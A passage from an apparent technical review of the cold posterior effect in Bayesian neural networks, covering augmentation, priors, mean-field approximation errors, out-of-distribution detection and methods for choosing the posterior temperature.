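| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
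| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling raised the accuracy by about four percentage points with augmentation, but lowered it under both kinds of normalisation without augmentation. Each result comes from a single chain of a stochastic-gradient sampler, not from HMC, but the differences are large and consistent. Wenzel and colleagues had also tried a ResNet-20 without augmentation or batch normalisation, and very little of the benefit of cooling remained. Its accuracy was 87.8% at T = 0.019 and 87.1% at T = 1, with almost the same NLL.

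Kapoor and colleagues explain how augmentation could act like a high temperature. Suppose each training image x_i has K possible augmented versions t_1(x_i) to t_K(x_i), and every training step picks one at random. Averaged over these choices, the gradient is that of the mean log-likelihood over the K versions, so the sampler approaches

p(θ) ∏_i ∏_j p(y_i | t_j(x_i), θ)^(1/K)

When each training image has K versions, each version counts as only 1/K of an example. The resulting posterior has a temperature of β = K relative to one that treats every version as a separate training image, and setting β = 1/K would undo the difference.

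Treating the versions as separate images may be wrong, though, because how much to cool depends on how much new information they contain. If an augmentation returned the original image every time, the formula would reduce to the ordinary posterior, and β = 1/K would count the same image K times. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Kapoor and colleagues, NLL was lowest at T = 1 with simple flips, between 0.01 and 0.1 with random crops, and at 10⁻⁴ or below with AugMix, which combines many kinds of distortion. The best temperature fell as the augmentation became more varied, which is good evidence that augmentation contributes to the effect.

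In 2022, Nabarro and colleagues built a valid likelihood for augmented data by averaging the network's predictions over the augmented versions of each image, but the cold posterior effect persisted. They concluded that the effect's absence without augmentation is an artefact of using the wrong model, one that leaves augmentation out. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood can still describe the data poorly, since nobody labelled the images by considering all their augmented versions. That is a fair point, but the result does show that making the likelihood formally valid is not enough to remove the effect.

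Augmentation is not necessary for the effect either. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Noci and colleagues (2021) produced it without augmentation, for example by training on a small part of the data, and concluded that it has no single cause. Adlam and colleagues also appear to have found the effect without augmentation, since they describe none in their Gaussian-process experiment.

The HMC study also included a detection test at T = 1. With one minus the confidence as the score, the HMC ensemble for CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.857 on CIFAR-100 and 0.881 on SVHN, compared with 0.853 on both for the deep ensemble. The single-network Mahalanobis detector did better than both ensembles, with 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and 0.991 on SVHN, although the HMC ensemble predicted best on familiar images.

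### Unsuitable priors

A Gaussian prior on every weight is convenient, but few people would choose it for the functions it produces. Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNet-20 networks from their prior and found that a typical one assigned nearly all the CIFAR-10 training images to the same few classes. They also found that the best temperature for simple networks fell as they made the networks deeper or wider, which could mean the prior does more harm in larger networks.

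Wenzel and colleagues tried prior variances from 0.001 to 10, and the best temperature was far below one for all of them, which suggests that the scale of the prior isn't the problem. The shape of the prior could matter instead. Cheng and colleagues report that Fortuin and colleagues (2022), using stochastic-gradient sampling, found that heavy-tailed priors, which allow occasional large weights, improved predictions and reduced the advantage of temperatures below one.

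Kapoor and colleagues read the same study more sceptically. For fully connected networks on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, they say the effect under a Gaussian prior was only about 0.25 percentage points of accuracy and was generally absent from calibration and OOD detection. For convolutional networks with augmentation, neither heavy-tailed nor correlated priors removed the effect. Izmailov and colleagues also found little difference between priors on the film reviews, where HMC reached 86.6% accuracy with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of Gaussians and 86.9% with the heavier-tailed logistic distribution.

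These comparisons cover simple distributions over single weights, so they don't show whether a prior designed for its effect on functions would help. The noisy Dirichlet model suggests that it can, because adding a prior on the network's predictions for the training images removed the advantage of temperatures below one where changes to the weight prior had not. This result also supports the label-noise explanation, since a prior over functions includes an assumption about how confident the labels should make the network.

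### Underfitting

Zhang proposes a condition that all these explanations must satisfy. The thesis proves that an incorrect prior or likelihood leads to a cold posterior effect only if the resulting Bayesian posterior underfits.

The connection between temperature and fit is easy to derive for the tempered posterior. Write λ = 1/β, so that the posterior is proportional to p(θ) exp(−λL(θ)). Differentiating the expected training loss gives

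d E[L] / dλ = −Var(L)

where the mean and variance are over networks sampled from the posterior. A variance is never negative, so cooling never raises the average training loss, and lowers it as long as the networks differ in how well they fit. In the example with networks A and B, the expected loss falls from 3.78 at β = 1 to 3.51 at β = 0.1. Cooling is thus a dependable way to improve the fit, whatever made it poor.

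Augmentation makes the fit poorer. Kapoor and colleagues found that networks trained with augmentation had a higher NLL on the original training images across a wide range of temperatures. This finding and the success of cooling when the assumed label noise is too high both agree with Zhang's result.

However, the effect does not always appear when the individual networks fit poorly. In the HMC study, the sampled networks fitted the training data less well than a conventionally trained network and were individually less accurate, but their average at T = 1 predicted better. Underfitting must therefore be judged for the posterior as a whole. It is also not a full explanation, since excessive label noise, augmentation and a bad prior can all produce it.

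### No guarantee on test error

Pitas and Arbel question whether the effect needs a special cause. Theorems about Bayesian inference typically show that the posterior concentrates on the true weights as data accumulate, provided that the model is correct. They do not establish which temperature minimizes the test error, which is what practitioners measure, when the training set is finite. PAC-Bayes bounds do limit the test error, and they contain a temperature that need not be one.

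They tested the argument with Laplace approximations around ten trained networks for each of four image data sets. Without augmentation, accuracy was almost always best at the coldest setting, where the approximation is practically a single network. The temperature with the best NLL was below, at or above one, depending on the data set. Some temperatures improved the ECE, but they also reduced accuracy, except on FashionMNIST. Whether cold posteriors "predict better" therefore depends on the measure.

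Izmailov and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against a general preference for the coldest setting, because their HMC ensembles at T = 1 were more accurate than a single trained network. A Laplace approximation adds Gaussian noise to the weights of a trained network. If that noise reaches weights that fit badly, accuracy will suffer even when the exact posterior would have done well. Pitas and Arbel acknowledge that their conclusions rest on this approximation, but they consider those conclusions consistent with published sampling results.

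The theoretical argument also has limits. A PAC-Bayes bound on the NLL concerns the average loss of the individual networks, not the loss of their averaged prediction. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class, their average NLL is 1.20, but the NLL of their averaged prediction is only 0.69. The bound does not account for this improvement, which is a main reason for using an ensemble. Also, when the model is correct, T = 1 does give the best test performance, though only on average. The argument of Pitas and Arbel shows that there is no reason to expect T = 1 to be best for an incorrect model, but it does not explain why the best temperature is so often below one instead of above.

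### The same data with different inference methods

Cheng and colleagues compared approximation methods by training small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all without data augmentation. For each data set, they combined four priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) with temperatures from T = 1 down to 10⁻⁷ and ran every combination with three random seeds. They measured accuracy, NLL, ECE and the root Brier score, based on squared errors of the predicted probabilities.

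The methods included Bayes by Backprop, IVON and a Laplace approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights. The other four were repulsive-particle methods. Two of them push the networks' weights apart, and the other two use the same methods to push the networks' predictions apart.

The inference method mattered much more than the prior. Curves for the four priors largely overlapped, even though a Cauchy prior allows far larger weights than a Gaussian one. They separated somewhat on FashionMNIST for one particle method, but the gap was small compared with the differences between methods. The cold posterior effect was strong for Bayes by Backprop and IVON, which also had the weakest results even at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation had a good NLL but a considerably worse ECE than the other methods. Particle methods often matched or outperformed ordinary training.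 Their results depended little on temperature when the repulsion acted on weights and somewhat more when it acted on predictions.

Augmentation therefore cannot be the only cause for the free-energy methods, because they used none. Label noise and the prior cannot be the only causes either, since they were the same for every method while the strength of the effect varied. Something in the mean-field approximation itself must contribute, and Cheng and colleagues cite evidence from Odgers and colleagues that it can make predictions too variable. This also explains how HMC could do well at T = 1 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation while mean-field methods on the same images did not.

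The weak effect of temperature for particles in weight space is harder to interpret. It could mean that these methods approximate the posterior well at T = 1. But the repulsion that T controls is already tiny when the networks' weights lie far apart, so changing T may simply have made little difference to training.

Several choices limit how far the results extend. Cheng and colleagues selected the learning rate, its schedule and the batch size by validation accuracy, separately for every combination, which may have favoured accuracy over calibration. They attribute a spike in the NLL and ECE of the Laplace approximation to this selection by accuracy. They kept the settings of each prior fixed, so the study compares shapes of prior rather than well-tuned priors. They tried no temperature above one, so they could not have found an optimum there. They advise choosing the inference method first,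 then tuning the temperature, and only then considering simple alternative priors. Because they did not measure OOD detection, this advice applies only to predictions on familiar inputs.

### A better model or a repair

Most of these explanations can be true at once. Curated labels, augmentation and a poor prior can each make the posterior fit too loosely, and a crude approximation can add variation that the exact posterior would not have. The disagreement is mainly about how much each contributes. Izmailov and colleagues claim that the effect is largely an artefact of augmentation. This is convincing for the sampling experiments on CIFAR-10, but it does not extend to the mean-field results of Cheng and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues claim that the various causes all concern misrepresented label noise, which is hard to reconcile with differences between inference methods that share the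 same likelihood.

A lower temperature gives a better model only when the labels were curated. If H people actually agreed on every label, the temperature β = 1/H follows from how the data arose, and someone who knew the procedure could have chosen that value before training. More loosely, a low β can express a belief that the training labels are reliable, as a small noise variance does in regression.

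With augmentation, the temperature compensates for a likelihood that gives each altered image an arbitrary weight. The compensation is exact only when the altered versions carry independent information, so in practice one has to find the temperature by trial. Cooling can also compensate for a bad prior or a mean-field approximation. This may greatly improve predictions, but it narrows the posterior without correcting the functions the prior favours or restoring the correlations the approximation leaves out. Zhang showed that a cold posterior is also an exact Bayesian posterior for another prior and likelihood, but that other model still needs its own justification. Pitas and Arbel's argument supports tuning the temperature and does not depend on either claim about the model.

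The distinction matters for inputs outside the training distribution, where there are no labels to check whether the fix worked. Izmailov and colleagues found one case in which cooling helped on such inputs. On MNIST digits with strong added noise, HMC at T = 1 lost accuracy much faster than a conventionally trained network, and lowering T to 10⁻³ closed the gap. Cooling improved the classification of the noisy digits, which is different from recognizing that they are unusual. Kapoor and colleagues note that trusting the training labels is no reason to want confident predictions everywhere. Their noisy Dirichlet prior favors confidence only on the training images, whereas a low temperature changes the posterior used for every prediction, including those for unfamiliar inputs.

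## Is the best temperature for calibration also the best for detection?

The best temperature for calibration is often not the best for detection. Cooling a mean-field posterior can bring its uncertainty closer to the correct value on familiar inputs while making it even more overconfident on unfamiliar ones. In a study that measured calibration and detection over a range of temperatures, one improved as the other worsened in three of five cases. The reason is easiest to see in linear regression, where both the exact posterior and its mean-field approximation have simple formulas.

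### Errors of the mean-field approximation

Mean-field approximations have a reputation for overconfidence because they give the weights too little variance. Odgers and colleagues show that this is true of the weights but not of every prediction. In their model, the output is θᵀx plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and each of the P weights has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/α. The exact posterior is then also Gaussian. Its covariance matrix Σ has P perpendicular principal axes, v_1 to v_P, with a variance of δ_q along axis v_q. The mean-field approximation has the same mean, but its axes must be the individual weights. Minimising the free energy gives weight p a variance d_p with

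1/d_p = Σ_q w_pq / δ_q

where w_pq is the square of the p-th coordinate of v_q. For each weight, the factors w_pq add up to one, so d_p is a weighted harmonic mean of the exact variances. A harmonic mean depends mostly on its smallest terms. A single direction that the data determine precisely can therefore make several weights look precisely known.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, each with a prior variance of 1, and the noise variance is also 1. All training inputs lie along the direction (1, 1), and their squared lengths add up to 99. The data therefore add 99 to the prior precision of 1 in this direction and nothing in the perpendicular direction, (1, −1). For an input of length one, the exact variance is 0.01 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). Both principal axes lie at 45° to the weights, so every w_pq is one half and 1/d_p = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5, which gives each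 weight a variance of 0.0198. Because the weights are independent and have equal variances, the predictive variance is 0.0198 for every input of length one. This is about twice the correct value for familiar inputs and a fiftieth of the correct value for unfamiliar ones.

The training data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. A posterior can represent this only if the weights are negatively correlated, which a mean-field approximation rules out.

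The two errors are linked. The ratio of mean-field to exact variance is 1.98 along the data and 0.02 across it, and the average of the two is exactly one. Odgers and colleagues prove this for any number of weights:

(1/P) Σ_q R(v_q) = 1

where R(v_q) is the ratio for an input along axis v_q. They say that they have no intuitive explanation, but the free energy suggests one. If the average ratio were above or below one, multiplying all the mean-field variances by a common factor would lower the free energy, so the approximation would not be the best one. A variance that is too small along some axes must therefore be too large along others.

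Their main result, Theorem 3.7, concerns the average over the training inputs x_n. Writing S for the mean-field covariance matrix, their proof gives

(1/N) Σ_n (x_nᵀ S x_n − x_nᵀ Σ x_n) = (σ²α/N) (Tr Σ − Tr S)

The left side is how much the mean-field predictive variance exceeds the exact one, on average. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which here is the total variance of the weights. This total is never larger under the mean-field approximation than under the exact posterior, so the right side is never negative. The mean-field posterior is therefore at least as uncertain as the exact one on the training inputs, on average, because it gives the weights too little variance. In the example, the total weight variance is 1.01 for the exact posterior and 0.04 for the approximation. The difference of 0.97 equals the excess predictive variance summed over the training inputs, 99 ×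 (0.0198 − 0.01).

### One temperature for two kinds of input

In this model, T only scales the mean-field variances, so matching the exact posterior variance requires T = 0.505 for familiar inputs and T = 50.5 for unfamiliar ones. At T = 0.505, the variance for unfamiliar inputs is 0.01, one hundredth of the exact value.

No temperature makes the variance useful for detection here. It is the same in both directions at every T, so the AUROC for inputs of equal length is always 0.5. Changing β instead doesn't help, because both weights then have 1/d_p = 1 + 49.5/β, so the variances remain equal.

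The error from the mean-field approximation depends on the angle between the data and the weight axes. In the earlier regression example, the training inputs lay along (1, 0), so the weights are uncorrelated in the exact posterior and the approximation is exact. The table gives results for data at other angles to the first weight's axis, with the same total squared length of 99. At every angle, the exact posterior variance is 0.01 along the data and 1 perpendicular to them.

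| Angle of the data | Mean-field variance, familiar | Mean-field variance, unfamiliar | T that matches familiar inputs | T that matches unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.010 | 1.000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10° | 0.018 | 0.244 | 0.57 | 4.1 |
| 45° | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.505 | 50.5 |

At 10°, the unfamiliar input's variance is 14 times the familiar input's, instead of 100 times. This still ranks the inputs correctly, although no single temperature gives both inputs the right uncertainty. At 45°, the variances no longer distinguish the two inputs, and the ranking can reverse if the unfamiliar input is shorter. For example, an input of length 0.25 across the data has an exact variance of 0.0625, above the familiar input's 0.01, but a mean-field variance of 0.0012, below the familiar input's 0.0198.

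With more weights, the mean-field approximation's error grows for familiar inputs and shrinks for unfamiliar ones. Suppose that the data still lie along a single direction, (1, 1, …, 1), with the same total squared length. The mean-field variance for an input of length one is then P/(P + 99). With 1,024 weights, this is 0.91, because the harmonic mean now contains one small variance and 1,023 large ones, and the large ones dominate. The prior variance is 1, so the data have barely reduced the approximation's uncertainty about familiar inputs. Matching the exact posterior takes T = 0.011 for familiar inputs and T = 1.1 for unfamiliar ones. Odgers and colleagues prove that as P grows, the mean-field variance approaches the prior variance for every input.

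### Tests against the exact posterior

They simulated this setting with 2 and with 1,024 weights, averaging the NLL over 10,000 repetitions. On familiar inputs, the best temperature was below one in both cases. It was much lower with 1,024 weights, where the mean-field posterior at T = 1 predicted far worse than the MAP solution. On inputs perpendicular to the data, the best temperature was above one with 2 weights and about one with 1,024. The model's prior and likelihood were correct and there was no data augmentation, so the approximation alone caused the cold posterior effect on familiar inputs.

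They then replaced the raw inputs with nonlinear features, which let a linear model fit curves while keeping the exact formulas. With 16 features, the mean-field posterior matched the exact one well on a simple curve. With 1,024 features, the mean-field posterior was far too uncertain near the data, although the exact predictions had hardly changed.

For tests on real data, they used regression tasks from the UCI repository, a public collection of data sets, with 500 features each. To create unfamiliar inputs, they sorted each data set by one variable and held out part of that variable's range. They tried 100 temperatures on each of 15 splits of the data and recorded which brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones. Because the best temperature could depend on how closeness is measured, they used several measures, including the KL divergence in both directions. On training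 data and familiar test data, the best temperature was below one on every measure. On unfamiliar data, it was always higher than on familiar data and often above one.

These experiments measure how well the approximation matches the exact posterior, and the simulations also measure the NLL, but neither measurement tests detection. In the two-weight example, if the model is correct, raising T from 1 to 50.5 lowers the expected NLL on unfamiliar inputs from 1.91 to 1.77 and raises it on familiar inputs from 1.42 to 1.52. Predictions on unfamiliar inputs improve, but the AUROC stays at 0.5. A perfect match to the exact posterior would not guarantee good detection either, because the exact posterior can be a poor detector.

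The evidence for neural networks is more limited. Odgers and colleagues used IVON to train two small networks, with 16 and 512 units per layer, on a sine-like curve. Both fitted the data reasonably well on average, but the larger network was much less certain where it had data, as the theory predicts. They call this evidence preliminary and had no exact posterior for comparison. They also cite two earlier findings that fit the pattern. Foong and colleagues (2019) showed that mean-field networks can underestimate the exact posterior's variance on some OOD inputs. Coker and colleagues (2022) showed that the predictions of certain mean-field networks return to the prior even on familiar inputs as the networks become wider.

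Odgers and colleagues suggest that excess variance on familiar inputs may also explain why posteriors that represent correlations, such as VIKING, do well. If so, a better approximation of the posterior could improve both calibration and detection, which lowering the temperature cannot do in linear regression.

### Low-rank posteriors

Toure and Stephens replace the mean-field posterior with one that allows some correlations between weights. They write each m × n weight matrix as W = ABᵀ, where A has m rows, B has n rows and both have only r columns. Each entry of A and B has an independent Gaussian, and training minimises the free energy over these Gaussians. A layer with 128 inputs, 128 outputs and r = 15 needs 7,680 learned numbers, compared with 32,768 for a mean-field posterior.

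All weights in one row of W depend on the same row of A, so a random change in one entry of A moves them together. The weights are therefore correlated even though the factors are independent. These correlations come from the factorisation and may differ from those of the exact posterior. The paper calls the posterior "singular" because all its probability lies on matrices of rank r or less, which have zero volume among all m × n matrices.

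They tested it on three tasks:

- With MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, small networks predicted deaths in intensive care from 44 measurements. The OOD inputs were newborn babies.
- Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, predicted the next hour's air pollution in Beijing from the previous 24 hours. The OOD data came from Guangzhou, which has a different climate.
- Transformers classified film reviews from SST-2 as positive or negative. The OOD texts were news articles.

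The detection score was mutual information for the two classification tasks and the standard deviation of the sampled predictions for air pollution. The table gives a calibration measure and the AUROC for each task. The rank-1 method keeps one fixed weight matrix and multiplies its rows and columns by random numbers.

| Method | Hospital: NLL | Hospital: AUROC | Air: ECE | Air: AUROC | Reviews: NLL | Reviews: AUROC |
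|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.300 | 0.738 | 0.317 | 0.730 | 0.434 | 0.657 |
| Mean-field | 0.401 | 0.770 | 0.111 | 0.492 | 0.552 | 0.622 |
| Low-rank | 0.433 | 0.802 | 0.114 | 0.710 | 0.527 | 0.640 |
| Rank-1 | 0.317 | 0.705 | 0.307 | 0.580 | 0.507 | 0.613 |
| SWAG | 0.359 | 0.634 | 0.216 | 0.585 | 0.556 | 0.613 |

The air pollution results are the clearest evidence that a model can be well calibrated but poor at detection, or the reverse. The mean-field and low-rank posteriors were almost equally well calibrated, but the mean-field posterior detected Guangzhou no better than guessing, while the low-rank posterior had an AUROC of 0.710. The deep ensemble detected Guangzhou best but had the worst calibration, with only 31% of the true values falling inside its 95% intervals. These results also count against the claim by Millard and colleagues that better calibration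 improves OOD detection, at least as a general rule.

On the hospital data, the low-rank posterior was the best detector but had the worst NLL in the table. Toure and Stephens interpret this as a trade-off between sharp predictions and useful uncertainty. But the NLL values are hard to interpret, because a model that ignored the inputs would have beaten every method in the table. About 8.6% of the test patients died, and giving every patient that risk would yield an NLL of 0.293. The methods probably did worse because training counted each death about twelve times as heavily as each survival, which inflates the predicted risks. The low-rank posterior's poor NLL may therefore reflect this weighting as much as the posterior itself.

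The reviews show no such trade-off, because the deep ensemble was best on both measures. Toure and Stephens improved both detection and calibration by combining five low-rank posteriors to cover several solutions. The AUROC rose to 0.731 and the NLL fell to 0.415, although they did this only once.

Not all the improvements over the mean-field posterior are reliable. The gain on air pollution is about ten times its standard error, but the gains on the other two tasks are little more than one standard error. The comparison with ordinary training is uninformative because a single network has no mutual information, so Toure and Stephens assign it an AUROC of 0.5. They don't report how well its confidence or entropy would have done.

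A toy regression in the same paper shows why wider uncertainty need not mean better detection. The sampled predictions of the low-rank posterior had a typical spread of 0.047 near the training data and 0.094 away from it, compared with 0.025 and 0.048 for the mean-field posterior. Toure and Stephens consider the wider spread safer, but it was almost twice as large in both places, so the ratio between unfamiliar and familiar inputs was nearly the same, at 2.0 for the low-rank posterior and 1.9 for the mean-field one. Raising T in linear regression has the same kind of effect.

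### The claim that a higher β helps

Toure and Stephens also discuss temperature directly. They write in their main text that a higher KL weight "may improve OOD detection but degrade in-distribution metrics", and in their appendix that it generally does improve detection. They reason that a very low weight lets the posterior collapse towards a single network, while a stronger pull towards the prior keeps some disagreement among networks.

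Their experiments do not test this claim separately. They chose the KL weight for each task by validation performance and report no comparison that changes only this weight and measures detection. The closest is a search over ranks on the Beijing data, which also used several KL weights. They conclude that a weight of 0.25 separated the best compromises more clearly than lower weights did, but this does not show that detection improved with β. In the same search, and in a similar one on the hospital data, higher ranks generally improved detection but worsened calibration, a trade-off that comes from the flexibility of the posterior rather than the temperature.

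Comparing the tasks gives weak evidence for the claim. The KL weight was 0.5 divided by the number of batches for the hospital data, 0.09 divided by the number of training examples for air pollution, and 0.001 divided by the number of batches for the reviews. With batches of 64 examples, these weights correspond to β = 32, 0.09 and 0.064 respectively if the software averaged the loss within each batch, as is usual. If it summed the loss, all three values are 64 times smaller. The mean-field and low-rank posteriors outperformed the deep ensemble at detection only on the hospital data, where β was highest. But the data, the networks and the unfamiliar inputs also differed between the tasks, so β may not be the cause.

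The reasoning behind the claim also has limits, because a low β need not remove all disagreement and a very high β returns the posterior to the prior. Raising β should therefore help at most up to some point, which will depend on the prior, the network and the approximation.

### Detection across a range of temperatures

*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Ober and colleagues, 2021), the study of heavy-tailed priors mentioned earlier, provides direct evidence because it measured detection at each value of T tested. The researchers sampled networks with a stochastic-gradient method at temperatures of one and below, running five chains for each combination of temperature, data set, network and prior. Each chain made 2,700 passes through the training data. They discarded the first 50 networks from each chain and kept the remaining 250.

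They used a three-layer fully connected network, a small convolutional network, and a ResNet-20. For networks trained on MNIST, they measured calibration on rotated digits and detection on pictures of clothing. The table shows the general effect of lowering T with Gaussian priors.

| Network and training data | Error and NLL | Calibration | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | better | worse | worse |
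| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | better | better | worse |
| Convolutional, MNIST | better | worse | worse |
| Convolutional, FashionMNIST | better | better | worse |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | better | worse | better |

Cooling improved the predictions in every row but worsened detection for all the small networks. On FashionMNIST, cooling improved calibration but worsened detection, while on CIFAR-10 it worsened calibration but improved detection. Choosing the temperature by ECE would have moved it in the wrong direction for detection in three of the five cases, and choosing it by NLL would have done so in four.

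Fortuin and colleagues found that their main observations also held when the prior variance was four times larger or smaller, and when the small networks used other activation functions. Temperatures above one generally did not improve performance, so the best tested temperature for detection in the small networks was around the standard T = 1.

Fortuin and colleagues do not establish why the ResNet-20 behaved differently. One possible reason is underfitting. If the posterior at T = 1 fits the training data loosely, its networks are uncertain about many familiar images, and cooling can reduce this uncertainty more than the uncertainty about unfamiliar ones. The small networks may already have agreed on familiar images at T = 1, so cooling mostly removed useful disagreement. An experiment with data augmentation, which they used for the ResNet-20, gives this explanation some support. When they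 turned augmentation off, the benefit of cooling for predictions almost disappeared. Sampling may also be a reason, because the chains for the ResNet-20 agreed with one another less well than most of those for the small networks.

For the ResNet-20 at low temperatures, a Gaussian prior that correlates neighbouring weights in a filter gave considerably better calibration and detection than the other priors. Fortuin and colleagues suspect that these networks overfit at very low temperatures and that the correlated prior limits the overfitting. The heavy-tailed priors that reduced the need for cooling in the fully connected networks left detection about the same on MNIST and made it worse on FashionMNIST, so a prior that removes the cold posterior effect does not necessarily improve detection.

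These results cover only a few data sets, and wider temperature sweeps, such as the one by Cheng and colleagues, often leave detection out.

The finding that temperatures above one did not help is compatible with the warm temperatures that Odgers and colleagues found for unfamiliar data, for two reasons. First, the sampler does not treat the weights as independent, so it does not have the mean-field error that a higher temperature would correct. Second, Odgers and colleagues were looking for the temperature that gives the right amount of uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Detection depends on how that uncertainty compares with the uncertainty on familiar inputs, and a higher temperature can raise both.

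## How can the temperature be set when the unfamiliar inputs are unknown?

A developer can use a validation set to measure accuracy, NLL and ECE at every temperature, but not how well the ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs, because the set contains none. Choosing the temperature by one of these measures assumes that a temperature that suits familiar inputs also suits unfamiliar ones, and the experiments of Fortuin and colleagues often contradicted this. Most selection methods still use only familiar data. The alternative is to add terms to the free energy that deal directly with calibration and unfamiliar inputs.

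### Sweeping or fitting the temperature

In a validation sweep, the developer trains a posterior at each of several temperatures and keeps the one with the lowest NLL on the validation data. This works with any inference method and directly measures the quality of the averaged predictions. But it takes a lot of compute, because the developer has to do a new run for every temperature.

Ng and colleagues replace the sweep with a single fit, adjusting T together with the weights to maximise the probability of the training labels. They then sample a posterior at the fitted T. In regression, T multiplies the assumed noise variance, so if that variance is 1 and the fitted network's mean squared error is 0.1, the fitted T is 0.1. A flexible network can push both its training error and T towards zero, so they stop training when the log-likelihood on validation data no longer improves.

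On CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, the fitted temperature gave an accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 88.4% at the default of T = 1. This matched the best result from a sweep over nine temperatures. Fitting the temperature was about eight times as fast as the sweep for the larger classifiers and four times as fast for small regression networks. The fitted temperature did not always improve on the default. For predicting the strength of concrete, the mean squared error was 0.082 at the fitted temperature and 0.075 at T = 1, although the margins of error overlap.

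The theory behind the method covers only linear regression with Gaussian noise. If a classifier's last layer is linear, the likelihood alone does not determine T, because doubling both T and that layer's weights leaves every probability unchanged. The value of T must then depend partly on where training starts and stops, and Ng and colleagues warn that a badly tuned optimiser can produce a poor temperature.

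The fitted T is essentially an estimate of the noise in familiar labels. Ng and colleagues designed it to improve the log-probability of familiar test labels, and they left other goals, such as a low ECE, to future work.

### Calibrating credible regions

Statisticians who work with smaller models often choose the temperature for another purpose, to correct how often credible regions contain the true parameter value. A 95% credible region is a set of parameter values that together have 95% of the posterior probability. If the model is correct and the data set is large, about 95% of such regions contain the true value when one repeats the study many times. If the likelihood is wrong, this proportion no longer matches the posterior probability. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews methods that restore the match by raising the likelihood to a power w, which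 is 1/β in the notation used here.

Syring and Martin choose w so that the regions contain the target value at the stated rate. Lyddon and colleagues match the posterior to the Bayesian bootstrap, which refits the model many times with random weights on the training examples. Holmes and Walker calibrate how much information the posterior gains over the prior. These methods usually lead to temperatures above one, whereas neural-network researchers usually choose temperatures below one. According to Ng and colleagues, this is because statisticians want reliable statements about parameters and often have small, noisy data sets, while neural-network researchers want good predictions and often have large data sets with almost no label noise.

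A single temperature usually cannot correct the uncertainty of every parameter. Suppose the posterior gives two parameters a variance of 1 each, but estimates from repeated data sets would have variances of 2 and 5. If the prior has little influence, β = 2 corrects the first variance but leaves the second far too small. The methods are also hard to apply to neural networks. Several compute the posterior many times. A network's weights also have no single true value for a region to contain, because different weights can give the same predictions.

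Even perfect coverage would concern repeated samples from the familiar distribution. Choosing β to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound has the same limitation.

### The data-emphasised objective

*Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2025) sets the temperature with a formula instead of a search. For a network with D weights and N training examples, Harvey and colleagues multiply the log-likelihood by D/N, which is the same as setting β = N/D. Their main aim is to learn other settings, such as the width of the prior, by gradient descent during a single training run. Blundell and colleagues had tried this with the standard free energy, without success.

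Harvey and colleagues explain why. To save computation, they give all the weights the same posterior variance. Suppose that the curvature of the loss, added up over all the weights, is h per training example, and that the prior variance is s². In linear regression, minimising the free energy then gives each weight the variance

variance = 1 / (Nh/(βD) + 1/s²)

When N = 1,000, D = 1,000,000, h = 100 and s² = 1, the posterior variance at β = 1 is 0.91. This is close to the prior variance of 1, so the sampled models hardly reflect the data. At β = N/D = 0.001, the posterior variance is 0.0099. Harvey and colleagues prove the general pattern for a regression model: as D grows with N fixed, the posterior variance approaches the prior variance under the standard objective, but not under theirs.

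A ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images reached a test accuracy of 28.6% with the standard objective and 87.3% with the proposed objective. On image and text classification tasks, one run of under three hours replaced a grid search of more than 88 hours, with comparable accuracy and no validation set.

In the same example, a thousand training examples with one output each can constrain at most 1,000 directions in weight space, so the exact posterior keeps a variance of 1 in at least 999,000 directions. The approximation at β = 0.001 gives every direction a variance of 0.0099, and so loses most of the disagreement that unfamiliar inputs could reveal. In a regression experiment, Harvey and colleagues found that their method matched the exact posterior best near the data but underestimated the variance far from the data. The formula N/D is a quick way to get good predictions from this kind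 of approximation, but a doubtful way to choose a detector's temperature.

### Small conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of labels that has a guaranteed chance of containing the correct one. It requires n labelled calibration examples that played no part in training. For a guarantee of 90%, the steps are:

1. For each calibration example, compute minus the log of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
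2. Sort these scores from low to high. The threshold is the score at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new input, compute the same score for every possible label, and include each label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

With 500 calibration examples, the threshold is the 451st score. Suppose this score corresponds to a probability of 0.08, and a new photograph gets probabilities of 0.70 for "cat", 0.20 for "dog" and less than 0.08 for every other label. The prediction set then contains "cat" and "dog". The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable.

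The guarantee holds for any β chosen beforehand, but β affects the size of the sets. In *On the Temperature of Bayesian Graph Neural Networks for Conformal Prediction*, Cha, Kang and Kang (2023) looked for the β that gives the smallest sets, since a set with fewer labels is more informative. If β is too low, the classifier is overconfident and gives some correct labels a tiny probability. The threshold must then be so lenient that many wrong labels also pass. If β is too high, all labels have similar probabilities and the sets are again large.

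Cha and colleagues tested this on graph neural networks, which process items together with the links between them. For Citeseer, a collection of 3,327 scientific papers linked by citations, the prediction sets were smallest at β = 0.004. For CIFAR-10 images converted into graphs of image regions, the best value was β = 0.001. Set size depended on calibration as well as accuracy. On Citeseer, β = 0.002 gave smaller sets than β = 0.008 despite its lower accuracy, because its probabilities were better calibrated. They also suggest a quick indicator of set size, the largest calibration gap in any confidence bin, divided by the accuracy. It followed set size better than the ECE did, but they call this result preliminary.

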